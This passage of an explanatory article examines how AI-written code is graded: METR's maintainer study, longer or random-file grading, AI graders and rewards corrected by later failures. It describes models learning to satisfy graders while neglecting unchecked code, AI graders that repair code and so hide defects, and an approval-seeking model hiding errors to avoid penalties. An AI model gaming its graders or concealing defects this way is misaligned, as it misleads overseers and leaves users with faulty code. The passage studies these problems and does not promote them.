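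The sample is also small, at 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54 to 80 percent. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The model that scored 50 percent in the example would score 63 percent if the true rate were 54 percent, and 43 percent if it were 80 percent. This uncertainty affects the size of the adjusted gap but not any model's raw acceptance rate.

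Other features of the study could have biased the results in either direction. METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed automated tests, which may have made them less suspicious. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, a common reason to send a patch back. But the models had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, which human authors usually can. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems, and newer models may do better. The human patches changed only about 17 lines on average, so the study provides little evidence about large codebases.

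### Longer grading

Companies could pay people to grade for longer. If the grader in the earlier comparison spends 200 hours on each codebase instead of 40, they can read 60 percent of it and find 30 percent of its defects. The better codebase then wins 80 percent of the time, ties 8 percent and loses 12 percent.

A company could reduce random errors just as much by spreading the hours across several codebases. If the grader spends 40 hours on each of five codebases from each model, they will again find an average of 6 defects in the worse model's work and 3 in the better one's, so the totals are just as informative about which model to prefer.

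Longer reading has an advantage for defects that involve two files. A grader who reads a random 60 percent of the files sees both parts of 36 percent of these defects, compared with about 1.4 percent for a grader who reads 12 percent of the files. Five readings of 12 percent each would together find about a fifth as many of these defects as one reading of 60 percent.

If graders always start with the login code, a model may learn to write careful login code and neglect the rest. If they choose files at random, every file has some chance of affecting the grade, so the error becomes random instead of systematic. Random selection doesn't help with defects that people would overlook in any file. Cotra similarly thinks that hiring more thoughtful graders would shift the model's incentive toward whatever those graders miss.

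AI can do some of the reading. The Qwen Team's agent inspects a whole codebase, writes its own tests and gives an overall score. Its best version chose among up to four codebases built for the same task, and 67 percent of the time it picked the one that passed the most tests. Earlier versions often read the code without running it and approved programs that looked right but weren't. Some repaired the code before grading it, which hid the defects.

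### Rewards corrected by later failures

Another approach is to wait and see what breaks. Suppose graders catch 30 percent of the defective programs, and later failures reveal half of those they missed. The combined *d* is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, and the share of wrong approvals falls from 34 percent to 21 percent. That is slightly better than if graders alone caught 60 percent.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, already trains its Composer model on signals from real use, including whether the model's edits stay in the codebase and whether users send a dissatisfied reply. In one test, the updated model's edits stayed in place 2.28 percent more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent. The company says these signals are noisy and require large amounts of data.

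These corrections arrive quickly because Cursor can produce a new version in about five hours. But estimates by Paina and colleagues suggest that many defects take years to surface. An edit with an undiscovered security hole stays in the codebase and counts as a success. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists making better use of longer-term training signals as future work.

A company could save its old grades, correct them as people find defects, and use them to train later models. It would have to trace each failure to the change that caused it, which the standard methods often get wrong, and some failures would never be noticed. The corrected grades would also describe an older model's mistakes.

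Correcting a reward later changes what a model gains from a hidden defect only if someone finds the defect. Cotra considers a company that replaces a reward with a large penalty whenever it discovers bad behaviour. She expects this to improve everyday behaviour, but thinks a model that aims for approval would still have reason to do things that people are unlikely to discover. A model might escape a penalty by writing a program that hides an error and carries on, when it would have been penalised for one that stops with a clear message.
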